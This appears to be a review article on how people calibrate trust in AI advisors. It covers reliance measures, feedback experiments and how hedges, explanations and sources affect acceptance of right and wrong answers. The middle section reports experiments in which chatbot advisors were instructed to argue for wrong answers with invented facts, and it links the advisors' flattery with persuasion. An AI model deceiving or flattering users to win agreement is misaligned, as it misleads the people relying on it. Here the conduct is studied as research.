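# How people calibrate trust in AI, and what signs that their concerns were considered do to it

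## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how much the system deserves that trust. The idea comes from research on automation (autopilots, ship navigation, factory controllers) and now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, diagnostic aids and tools that advise on loans. People who use these systems often cannot check an answer before they have to act on it, so they judge by how the system did last time, how the answer reads, and what they have heard about the people who made it.

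Some of what people see or hear about an AI system concerns whether anyone considered people like them. A company may consult patients before releasing a medical chatbot, publish a statement of principles, or train the chatbot to acknowledge a user's worry before answering. Such signs may accompany a better system or only make a system look better. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of trust that separates it from behavior, and a way to count how often trusting was right.

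### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude. It is a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. The agent can be a machine or another person. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving an autopilot on or taking advice. Lee and See connect the two with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent action, as when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on.

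A system's trustworthiness is how well it does its job. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 papers, describes trust as calibrated when the trustworthiness people perceive matches the system's actual trustworthiness. Too much trust is overtrust, and too little is distrust or undertrust. Lee and See give examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not step in even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

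Lee and See describe two properties of trust besides whether its overall level is right. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. Someone who trusts a chatbot on French grammar but doubts it on drug doses has trust with high functional specificity. A person can have the right overall level of trust but no resolution if they correctly believe that an assistant is right four times in five but have no idea which answers are wrong.

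*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no single definition of appropriate trust in the field. In management research, the standard definition of trust comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which treats it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whom one may be unable to monitor. This willingness is closer to action than the attitude that Lee and See call trust. Lee and See's definition is more convenient for AI advice because it leaves open whether the person then follows the advice.

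### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues' more lasting contribution is their account of three qualities people judge in someone they might trust. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a good analyst may still be bad at dealing with customers. Benevolence is how much the other party seems to wish the trusting person well, apart from self-interest. Integrity is adherence to principles the trusting person finds acceptable, and people judge it from past consistency, other people's reports, and whether words match deeds.

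Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee looking for a mentor. If the employee confides a mistake, an able and honest manager with no attachment to the employee might use it in the company's interest. A kind manager who lacks ability may not know who in the organisation should hear what, and can seriously damage the employee's career.

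This model is about parties who seem to have a will of their own, so it fits software awkwardly. Lee and See adapt it by replacing ability with performance (what the system does and how reliably), integrity with process (how it works and whether that suits the situation), and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it). They add that whether people credit a machine with good purpose often depends on whether someone has told them what the designers intended. With a chatbot, the motives in question are usually the company's, and a user may think well of the company but poorly of the AI model, or the reverse.

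Signs of consideration are mostly evidence about purpose and principle. They bear on benevolence and integrity, whereas the accuracy of an answer depends on ability. But consultation can also improve a system's ability if it turns up a failure that the developers had missed and they fix it. People also make this connection themselves. According to Lee and See, they infer how a system works from what its designers meant it to do, and estimate how well it performs from how it works. So a person who learns that a company listened to patients may come to expect more accurate medical answers without having seen any evidence on accuracy. That inference has some basis, since makers who listen may also test more carefully, but each step can fail.

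Lee and See draw on research about close relationships to argue that trust based on motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. If the same holds for AI, which is far from certain, a user who trusts an AI because its company seems well-intentioned would be slower to adjust that trust when the answers turn out to be wrong.

### Questionnaires and counts

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had participants rate four statements from 1 to 7. Two are general statements that the AI is trustworthy, one is about reliable support, and the fourth is "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." Averaging such items combines judgments of the AI's ability with judgments of its benevolence. Suppose a reassuring notice raises only the best-interests rating, from 4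 to 6. The average rises by half a point, although nobody's view of the system's accuracy has changed.

Measures of reliance count what people do. The simplest is the agreement rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out together with the switch fraction:

$$\text{Agreement rate} = \frac{\text{decisions that match the AI's advice}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

$$\text{Switch fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions the person changed to match the AI}}{\text{decisions where the two first disagreed}}$$

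The agreement rate includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the advice, while the switch fraction excludes them. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was good.

Where the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

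If a person values a house at 200,000, hears 260,000 from the AI and settles on 215,000, they have moved 15,000 of the 60,000 toward the AI's estimate, which is a weight of advice of 0.25. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it. The measure doesn't take into account whether the AI's valuation was accurate.

Schemmer and colleagues bring correctness in. Participants first answer alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Half of the eight possible combinations of right and wrong drop out, because where the AI merely confirms what the person already thought, nobody can say whom the person relied on. The rest yield two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

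$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept their own right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and someone who perfectly distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice would score 1 on both. Someone who always gives in to the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never listens scores the opposite, so either ratio is close to useless on its own. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed the features behind the advice, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation, so reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look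 like an improvement.

These ratios require people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this two-step design. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may anchor on their first guess, and that many real decisions include no unaided first step. This makes the design seriously limited for studying chatbots, which people commonly consult because they have no answer of their own. The natural measure in that case compares how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

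Even that comparison can miss what an answer leaves out. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, distinguish errors of commission, where people act on bad advice without checking it, from errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system gave no alert. If every sentence in a medical answer were correct but the answer left out a crucial warning, the comparison would count the answer as correct and accepting it as appropriate.

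### Why what people say and what they do come apart

Questionnaire scores only loosely predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so it explained about 18 percent of the variation in how often they did so.

One reason is that an attitude concerns the system as a whole and builds up over time, while reliance is a decision about one piece of advice. A person can think highly of an assistant and still see that today's answer is wrong. Another reason is that much besides trust affects behaviour. For example, people without an alternative will use a system they distrust. Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, and name time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence among the other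 influences.

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports a split of this kind from interviews and think-aloud sessions with students. The students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They rated the experts as more knowledgeable but found the AI socially easier to turn to. A sign of consideration, such as a warm reply, could similarly make people use a chatbot more without changing how accurate they think it is. The evidence is qualitative, so it gives little indication of how common the pattern is.

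People's beliefs about a system can also become more accurate while their behaviour stays the same. In a 1994 experiment described by Mehrotra and colleagues, Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system, an early kind of advice program. The users' confidence moved closer to the system's real reliability, but their willingness to take its advice hardly changed.

The reverse happened in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. About 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the reviews chosen for the test. One group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. RAIR was 38.9 percent in that group and 29.6 percent in the other, a borderline statistically significant difference, while RSR barely differed (69.5 and 71.9 percent). Average trust on the questionnaire was 4.40 with the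 highlights and 4.45 without, so the questionnaire alone would have missed the possible difference in RAIR.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a user accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The company then adds a notice that it designed the assistant with users' concerns in mind, but does not change the assistant. The user now accepts 72 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones.

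| | Before the notice | After the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 12 (60%) | 18 (90%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 15 points | 0 points |
| All answers accepted, of 100 | 72 | 90 |
| Right answers rejected | 20 | 8 |
| Correct final decisions, if each is a yes-or-no question | 68 | 74 |

Acceptance has risen by a quarter, and scores on a trust questionnaire would very likely have risen too. But the user used to accept right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, and now accepts nine in ten of both, which is no better than rejecting one answer in ten at random.

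The last row is the awkward one, because accuracy went up. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so the user made 60 + 8 = 68 correct decisions before the notice and 72 + 2 = 74 after it. Schoeffer and colleagues explain how this can happen. If a person cannot tell right advice from wrong and accepts a share *A* of it, from an AI that is right a share *p* of the time, their expected accuracy is

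$$A \cdot p + (1 - A)(1 - p).$$

With *p* at 0.8, this comes to 63.2 percent for someone who blindly accepts 72 percent of the advice, 74 percent for someone who blindly accepts 90 percent, and 80 percent for someone who accepts all of it. The user was almost five points above the matching blind figure before the notice and exactly level with it afterwards. All of the improvement came from accepting more advice from an assistant that is usually right, which more than made up for the judgement the user had lost.

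Whether the notice helped therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *r* be the harm from rejecting a right answer and *w* the harm from accepting a wrong one, with no harm from correct decisions. The total goes from 20*r* + 12*w* to 8*r* + 18*w*, a change of 6*w* − 12*r*, so the user ends up worse off whenever accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. If each error does one unit of harm, the total falls from 32 to 26. If rejecting a right answer still does one unit but accepting a wrong one does five, as it easily might when the question is about medicines and rejection only means asking a pharmacist, the total rises from 80 to 98.

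In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw the advice as a single verdict, and by 3.8 points when they saw it broken down by type of input. But there was no evidence that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently, so the higher rate doesn't show that participants became better at telling good advice from bad.

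### The signs, and a test for them

Signs of consideration take four main forms:

- being asked, as when a hospital invites patients to comment on a chatbot before it goes into use;
- hearing that the maker asked others, for instance from a line on a website about workshops with disabled users;
- a seal or statement, which may come from the maker or from an outside body;
- a reply that shows concern, by naming the user's worry or saying that the answer takes it into account.

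The test for any intervention is whether it helps people tell good systems or answers from bad ones, or only raises trust. Wischnewski and colleagues applied a similar rule when they chose studies for their survey. They excluded experiments that compared trust with and without an intervention, such as an explanation, but did not relate that trust to what the system could do, because without that information no one can tell whether a rise in trust is appropriate.

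Trust in a system and trust in its individual answers need separate treatment. A seal could help people choose between assistants if better assistants carry it more often than worse ones. It cannot help them identify an assistant's wrong answers, because it looks the same beside every answer. For that, people need feedback on earlier answers or some feature of the answer that varies with its correctness. The concern shown in a reply can vary from one answer to the next, so it might in principle help people judge a particular answer, but only if it appears more often, or in a different form, when the answer is sound.

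A sign can pass the test even if it lowers trust, as a consultation report would if it led people to avoid a weak system. A sign that fails the test may still help people who underrate a good assistant by pushing them to use it, as happened to the user in the example while errors did little harm. The same sign would have pushed that user just as strongly towards an assistant that was right half the time.

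## Learning an AI's reliability from its right and wrong answers

Users who find out which of an assistant's earlier answers were right have direct evidence of its ability, which a notice about the company's good intentions cannot give them. People learn about colleagues and weather forecasts the same way. This is harder with chatbots because users often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, even afterwards.

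### The feedback loop

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) is about hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, sometimes produce. It describes how users learn a system's reliability as a loop, adapted from earlier work by Blöbaum. A user starts with a goal and some expectation of the system, decides whether to trust the answer, acts on it and judges the result. That judgement then shapes what the user expects next time.

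Take someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula. They paste it in, and within seconds the sheet shows a sensible total or an error message. How far should that one result move them? Suppose they think it equally likely that the chatbot gets nine formulas in ten right or only six in ten. By Bayes' rule, they should multiply the odds between those two possibilities by how much better one of them predicts the result:

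$$\text{after a right answer: } \frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5 \text{ in favour of the higher rate}$$

$$\text{after a wrong answer: } \frac{0.4}{0.1} = 4 \text{ in favour of the lower rate}$$

It takes more than three right answers to regain the trust lost to one wrong answer. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Han and Ko, who found that conspicuous errors can cut trust sharply and that later corrections may repair only part of the damage. This asymmetry need not be a bias, because when a system is usually right, an error carries more information than a success.

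All of this assumes the person notices the error. If a wrong formula produces a believable total, they will count it as a success and trust the chatbot slightly more.

Most answers are also harder to check than a spreadsheet formula. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways feedback can fail. It can come too late to learn from, as with advice about investments, diet or careers. It can be hard to interpret, since a job application may fail for many reasons besides the chatbot's edits to the cover letter. And many historical, political or personal questions are never settled.

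Distrust can also keep people from learning how reliable chatbots are, because people who avoid chatbots don't see how well the chatbots would have answered them. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey report, 44 percent of chatbot users said they trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. Good experiences may have raised users' trust, but people who already trusted chatbots were probably also quicker to start using them, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two effects.

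### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested the loop with assistants whose accuracy they controlled. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that 90 students in a trial run got 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor in a text chat, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again.

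In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and let it make false statements. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

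| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
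| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

*Share of participants who adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question, by the advisor's record on the first four.*

Experiments 1 and 2 had 123 and 128 participants, all psychology students, and used the same procedure except for the feedback. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference to whether students followed its advice. With feedback, students followed the always-wrong assistant less, but 61 percent still took its advice on the fifth question after seeing it fail on the first four. Each student had felt least sure about that fifth question, so some would have changed their minds anyway, about 40 percent by the researchers' estimate.

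Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. It also made the assistant's advice on the last question much harder to accept, by having the assistant argue for the wrong answer to the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average). With feedback, 67 percent of students followed the assistant that had been right until then, and 21 percent followed the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference well within chance with only 97 students in those two groups.

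The students behind the 67 percent figure gave up a correct answer, one they had been almost sure of, because an assistant with a perfect record told them to, so the figure should not be read as a success. Feedback made students harder to mislead when the assistant had been wrong before (21 percent were misled, against 48 percent without feedback) and easier to mislead when it had been right (67 percent against 38 percent). With feedback, their trust better matched the assistant's general reliability, as it should, but students whose assistant had been right became worse at judging the particular answer in front of them. A track record gives a user a sensible starting point for judging the next answer, but it does not help them notice when that answer is an exception.

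The one-line hints, which named an answer without arguing for it, swayed 17 percent of students overall, compared with 42 percent for conversations. Yet the hints' record of right and wrong answers mattered in roughly the same way. The students may simply have learned that a source tended to be right, without forming a closer bond with the chatbot. The evidence is mixed, since feedback did seem to matter somewhat more in conversations when the researchers measured changes in confidence.

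### Trust that starts high

Students who got no feedback in Experiment 2 followed the assistants almost as readily as students in Experiment 1 followed one with a confirmed perfect record. Jones and colleagues had expected students to start out wary and to trust an assistant more as it proved reliable. They conclude instead that trust in AI advice starts high and people mostly lose it. That conclusion is a little too strong. In Experiment 4, a perfect record did not significantly raise reliance above its level in the first conversation (83 percent, rising to 90), but reliance rose from 74 to 90 percent in a fairer comparison that matched how often the assistant argued for the truth.

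Experiment 4 also compared AI with human advisors. It recruited 386 American adults online, used the newer GPT-5, and gave everyone feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83 percent of the time and with a human 65 percent of the time. They didn't know in advance which kind of advisor they would get, though 94 percent of those who talked to the AI guessed that it was one.

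This study compared a chatbot with other members of the public, so it offers little evidence about how people would weigh AI advice against an expert's. The human advisors were fellow participants who had just struggled with the same questions, and in 48 percent of conversations they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Some defended correct answers with invented facts, such as Mount Everest being less than a mile tall, which may be why a perfect record helped them so little.

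### Noticing an error without learning from it

Students without feedback noticed some of the assistants' errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. In Experiment 2, students rated the always-right assistant as making fewer errors than the always-wrong one. But by the fifth question, they had not become warier of the assistant that had been wrong. They seem to have been sure enough to reject a particular claim but not to conclude that its source was unreliable.

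Prior knowledge can partly substitute for feedback. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that an AI arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood when participants were 90 percent confident in their own answer. The estimated advantage was only about one point when they were 50 percent confident. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, where prior knowledge protects them least.

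The design also removed a clue that people can use in ordinary life. Earlier research by Pescetelli and Yeung, which Jones and colleagues discuss, found that people can judge human advisors without feedback by noticing who confidently agrees with them. This works as long as their own answers are mostly right. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had been wrong on half of them and the advisor agreed on half, which made agreement useless for judging the advisor. A nurse who tries a chatbot on questions about her own ward has a much better test. The result may not carry over to her questions about tax, since a model can be good at one subject and poor at the other.

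In the three student experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were slightly harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale. Students who rated themselves as knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than other students.

The researchers also examined which of the AI's behaviors were associated with persuasion, and flattery stood out. When the AI's opening message included flattery, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high, even after controlling for how the participant had opened. The study did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. It can hardly explain most of the AI's success either, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered participants in only 8 percent of comparable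 conversations, against 40 percent for GPT-4.5. Acknowledging the participant's view, a small sign of consideration, was associated with less persuasion, but that link disappeared after controlling for other features of the conversation, including how much the participant had objected.

These results may not fully apply outside the laboratory. Real assistants are not wrong every time, and they do not usually argue for an answer they were assigned. The participants earned nothing for being right, were told not to look anything up, and had only five short chats in one sitting, little practice compared with months of use. All the no-feedback results come from students at a single American university. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The effect of feedback is more secure, since it appeared both between the first two experiments and under random assignment in the third.

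### What people say about checking

Ordinary users' accounts of their own trust are more reassuring. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people online about ChatGPT, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, using mainly open questions. Of the 187 who used such tools, 68 percent had come across hallucinations. When asked how this had affected their trust, 49 percent reported no change, 20 percent a small loss and 31 percent a large one. Many described adjusting their trust to the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," but put the figure at 70 to 80 percent when the answer had to be correct.

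Of the users, 38 percent said they always verified what the chatbot told them, 51 percent said they did so selectively, and 11 percent said they never did. If these reports are accurate, most of these users learn from their own checks whether the chatbot was right, and they check where errors would harm them most.

There are reasons to doubt its accuracy. Some people who claimed to check everything also admitted relying on the chatbot's summaries without question. Others lost trust only when the survey itself showed them an example of a hallucination, so they had not learned about the problem from using the chatbot. Several said they checked when an answer looked odd, which catches clumsy errors but misses the most convincing hallucinations, since hallucinations are by definition plausible.

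A far larger survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), gives a less flattering picture. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who use AI at work, 66 percent said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, 24 percent only rarely and 42 percent at least sometimes. Ryser and colleagues cite the 66 percent as the share who rely on AI without verifying it, which makes it sound like a habit for all of them. About half of employees said they regularly engaged critically with AI, such as by verifying its output, and 56 percent said AI had led them to make mistakes in their work. Gillespie and colleagues warn that even an anonymous survey may understate careless use, because people like to look responsible.

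They also found that employees who trusted AI more were less likely to examine its output critically, after controlling for their knowledge of AI and several other factors. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests how people could stop learning how reliable an AI is. People who trust a system check it less, so they discover fewer of its errors and have less reason to lower their trust.

Records of behaviour would be stronger evidence than either survey, but few exist. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 9,830 Claude conversations from one week for *The AI Fluency Index* (2026). When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation than when it didn't. They may have tested the app or looked up the facts elsewhere, which Anthropic could not see.

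Some of the gap between what people report and what Jones and colleagues observed comes from differences between the two situations. The survey respondents could use a search engine, while the researchers had told the experimental participants not to. Respondents also can't report errors they didn't notice, and when asked about their habits, they may describe the rule they try to follow, which is easier to keep in mind when filling in a form than when reading a fluent assistant's argument.

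But the gap between reported trust and reliance also appears within the experiments, which measured both in the same people. In Experiment 1, students gave the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, though 61 percent of them had just taken its advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of studies in risky settings, also found that when people report less trust in a system, they do not consistently rely on it less. A user's claim that a bad experience has made them careful is therefore decent evidence of their attitude but weak evidence of what they will do with the next answer.

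### Safeguards that leave no trace in the answer

The evidence so far concerns answers that somebody could in principle check, but much of what people worry about in AI can't be checked that way. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults, found that about seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Ordinary use can do little to confirm or correct either view. A chatbot gives the same answers whether its maker stores conversations carelessly or deletes them, and if data leaks, the victim may never learn where the leak started.

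Rare failures are nearly as hard to learn about. Suppose one medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 questions and another once in 10,000. Someone who asks 200 questions has an 82 percent chance of getting no dangerous answer from the riskier chatbot and a 98 percent chance of getting none from the safer one. So if all 200 go well, the evidence that they have the safer one is only

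$$\frac{0.9999^{200}}{0.999^{200}} \approx \frac{0.98}{0.82} \approx 1.2$$

to one, which is weaker than the evidence from a single correct spreadsheet formula in the earlier example. The calculation also generously assumes that the user would recognise a dangerous answer on sight.

Other defects show up only in comparisons that no individual user can make. If a chatbot misses the signs of a heart attack more often in women than in men, a woman who consults it cannot tell, because she sees only her own answers.

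Feedback on answers also reveals little about motives. After Experiment 1, Jones and colleagues asked students whether the always-wrong assistant had been making honest errors or following instructions to mislead them. The students found both explanations about equally likely, although they had just watched it fail four times and it had in fact been instructed to mislead them. An outside tester who can run thousands of cases, or inspect how a company handles its data, could settle many of these questions, but users have to rely on what testers and companies choose to publish and on how the answers read.

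## Confidence, explanations and citations as grounds for trust

People who never find out whether a chatbot's answer was right have to judge it by features of the text, such as how sure it sounds, whether it comes with an explanation and whether it links to sources. Unlike a seal, these features can differ from one answer to the next.

### Sounding sure

How much people rely on an answer depends strongly on how confident it sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. They relied on 96 percent of those that began "I am certain it's", 68 percent of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", and none that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's".

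This would be sensible if chatbots mainly hedged their mistakes. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and recorded how the models worded their answers when nobody had asked about confidence. The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply the odds that an answer is wrong by

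$$\text{after a hedge: } \frac{24.7}{11.1} \approx 2.2 \qquad\qquad \text{after no hedge: } \frac{75.3}{88.9} \approx 0.85$$

So a hedge is a real warning, but three quarters of the errors came without one, and its absence is hardly reassuring.

Each question also had a version with a crucial detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" with the name Geronimo removed. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52 percent of the time, and they hedged these errors about as often as their errors on complete questions. Sadi and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they might signal doubt better with more reasoning.

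### What the model's wording leaves out

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these often indicate its accuracy better than its wording does. Researchers can read out the probabilities as a measure of the model's confidence, but users normally don't see them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's estimates of the chance that each answer was right. In the first set of experiments, 122 participants made these estimates after reading ordinary explanations from one of three models, all now superseded.

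The comparison uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants also overestimated the models' overall accuracy. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was too high and had little resolution.

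Further experiments varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers that came with only a statement of confidence. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the statement alone). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may encourage the problem, since developers train models on human preferences and people tend to prefer detailed answers.

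They also estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to agree rather than running a new experiment. Participants' estimates were better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers better, but their own final answers were no more accurate. The questions were too hard for most of them. When participants rejected a model's answer, their replacement was right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions.

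*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a similar result from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. Seeing confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence advice than low-confidence advice, but their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A low-confidence score is useful to someone who has a better way to reach the answer, such as relevant knowledge or a pharmacist to ask. Uncertainty displays may therefore need guidance on which cases the person handles better than the AI.

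### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Poelitz and colleagues' experiment tested the effect of placing hedges differently. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks one from a set that the person can't see. The 210 participants judged whether the AI had picked correctly. Those who saw only the AI's original messages accepted 78 percent of the wrong picks and could not tell them from the right ones (AUC 0.50).

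Another group saw a precise description of each chosen piece, plus a hedge on wrong picks only, which was possible because the researchers knew which picks were wrong. This group accepted 36 percent of the wrong picks and still accepted 74 percent of the right ones. A final group saw the same hedge wherever the model's own uncertainty was high, but that signal identified errors barely better than chance. Participants heeded these hedges too, and their decisions did not improve.

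A cue can help users calibrate their trust only if it varies with correctness and they can see the variation. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the AI's internal probabilities varied with correctness, but users couldn't see them. The badly placed hedges in the puzzle game were easy to read but had little to do with whether the AI was right.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this rule. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. Two groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, so the hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was right. Even so, people accepted wrong answers less often with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" (48 percent) than without one (56 percent), while their acceptance of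 right answers fell only from 92 to 89 percent.

This is likely because these participants could look things up. They reported using their own web search for 34 percent of answers with first-person hedges and 23 percent of unhedged answers, even though the hedges carried no information. Participants in the puzzle experiment had no other source to check. A cue that fails the rule can therefore still help if it prompts people to check the answer against a better source.

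The effect also depended on the wording. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15 percentage points and of right answers by 12, which is closer to a general loss of trust. These breakdowns by correctness were exploratory, and the overall result is firmer. Participants who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 63.9 percent for those who saw no hedges. Poelitz and colleagues wrongly cite this experiment as one in which hedging did not improve accuracy. But people without the AI did about as well as the first-person group, at 74.2 percent, so the hedges mostly undid the harm from an assistant that was wrong half the time.

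Better hedging also has limits. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed how well models' confidence signals separate right from wrong answers to realistic factual questions, and found that most scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on the same measure. In its example, a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time could cut its error rate to 5 percent only by withholding more than half of its right answers. If it hedged those answers instead, users would see warnings on many correct answers.

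### Explanations

A chatbot's explanation usually gives reasons to believe its answer, but these may not be the reasons the model produced it. The difference matters especially if the model is biased. Users tend to infer that an answer with good reasons behind it is more likely to be right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 American adults and a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no questions after seeing Theta's answers, which were right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

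| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | Correct decisions if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

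*The last two columns follow from the first two. The 90 percent column assumes that people would accept right and wrong answers from a more accurate AI at the same rates.*

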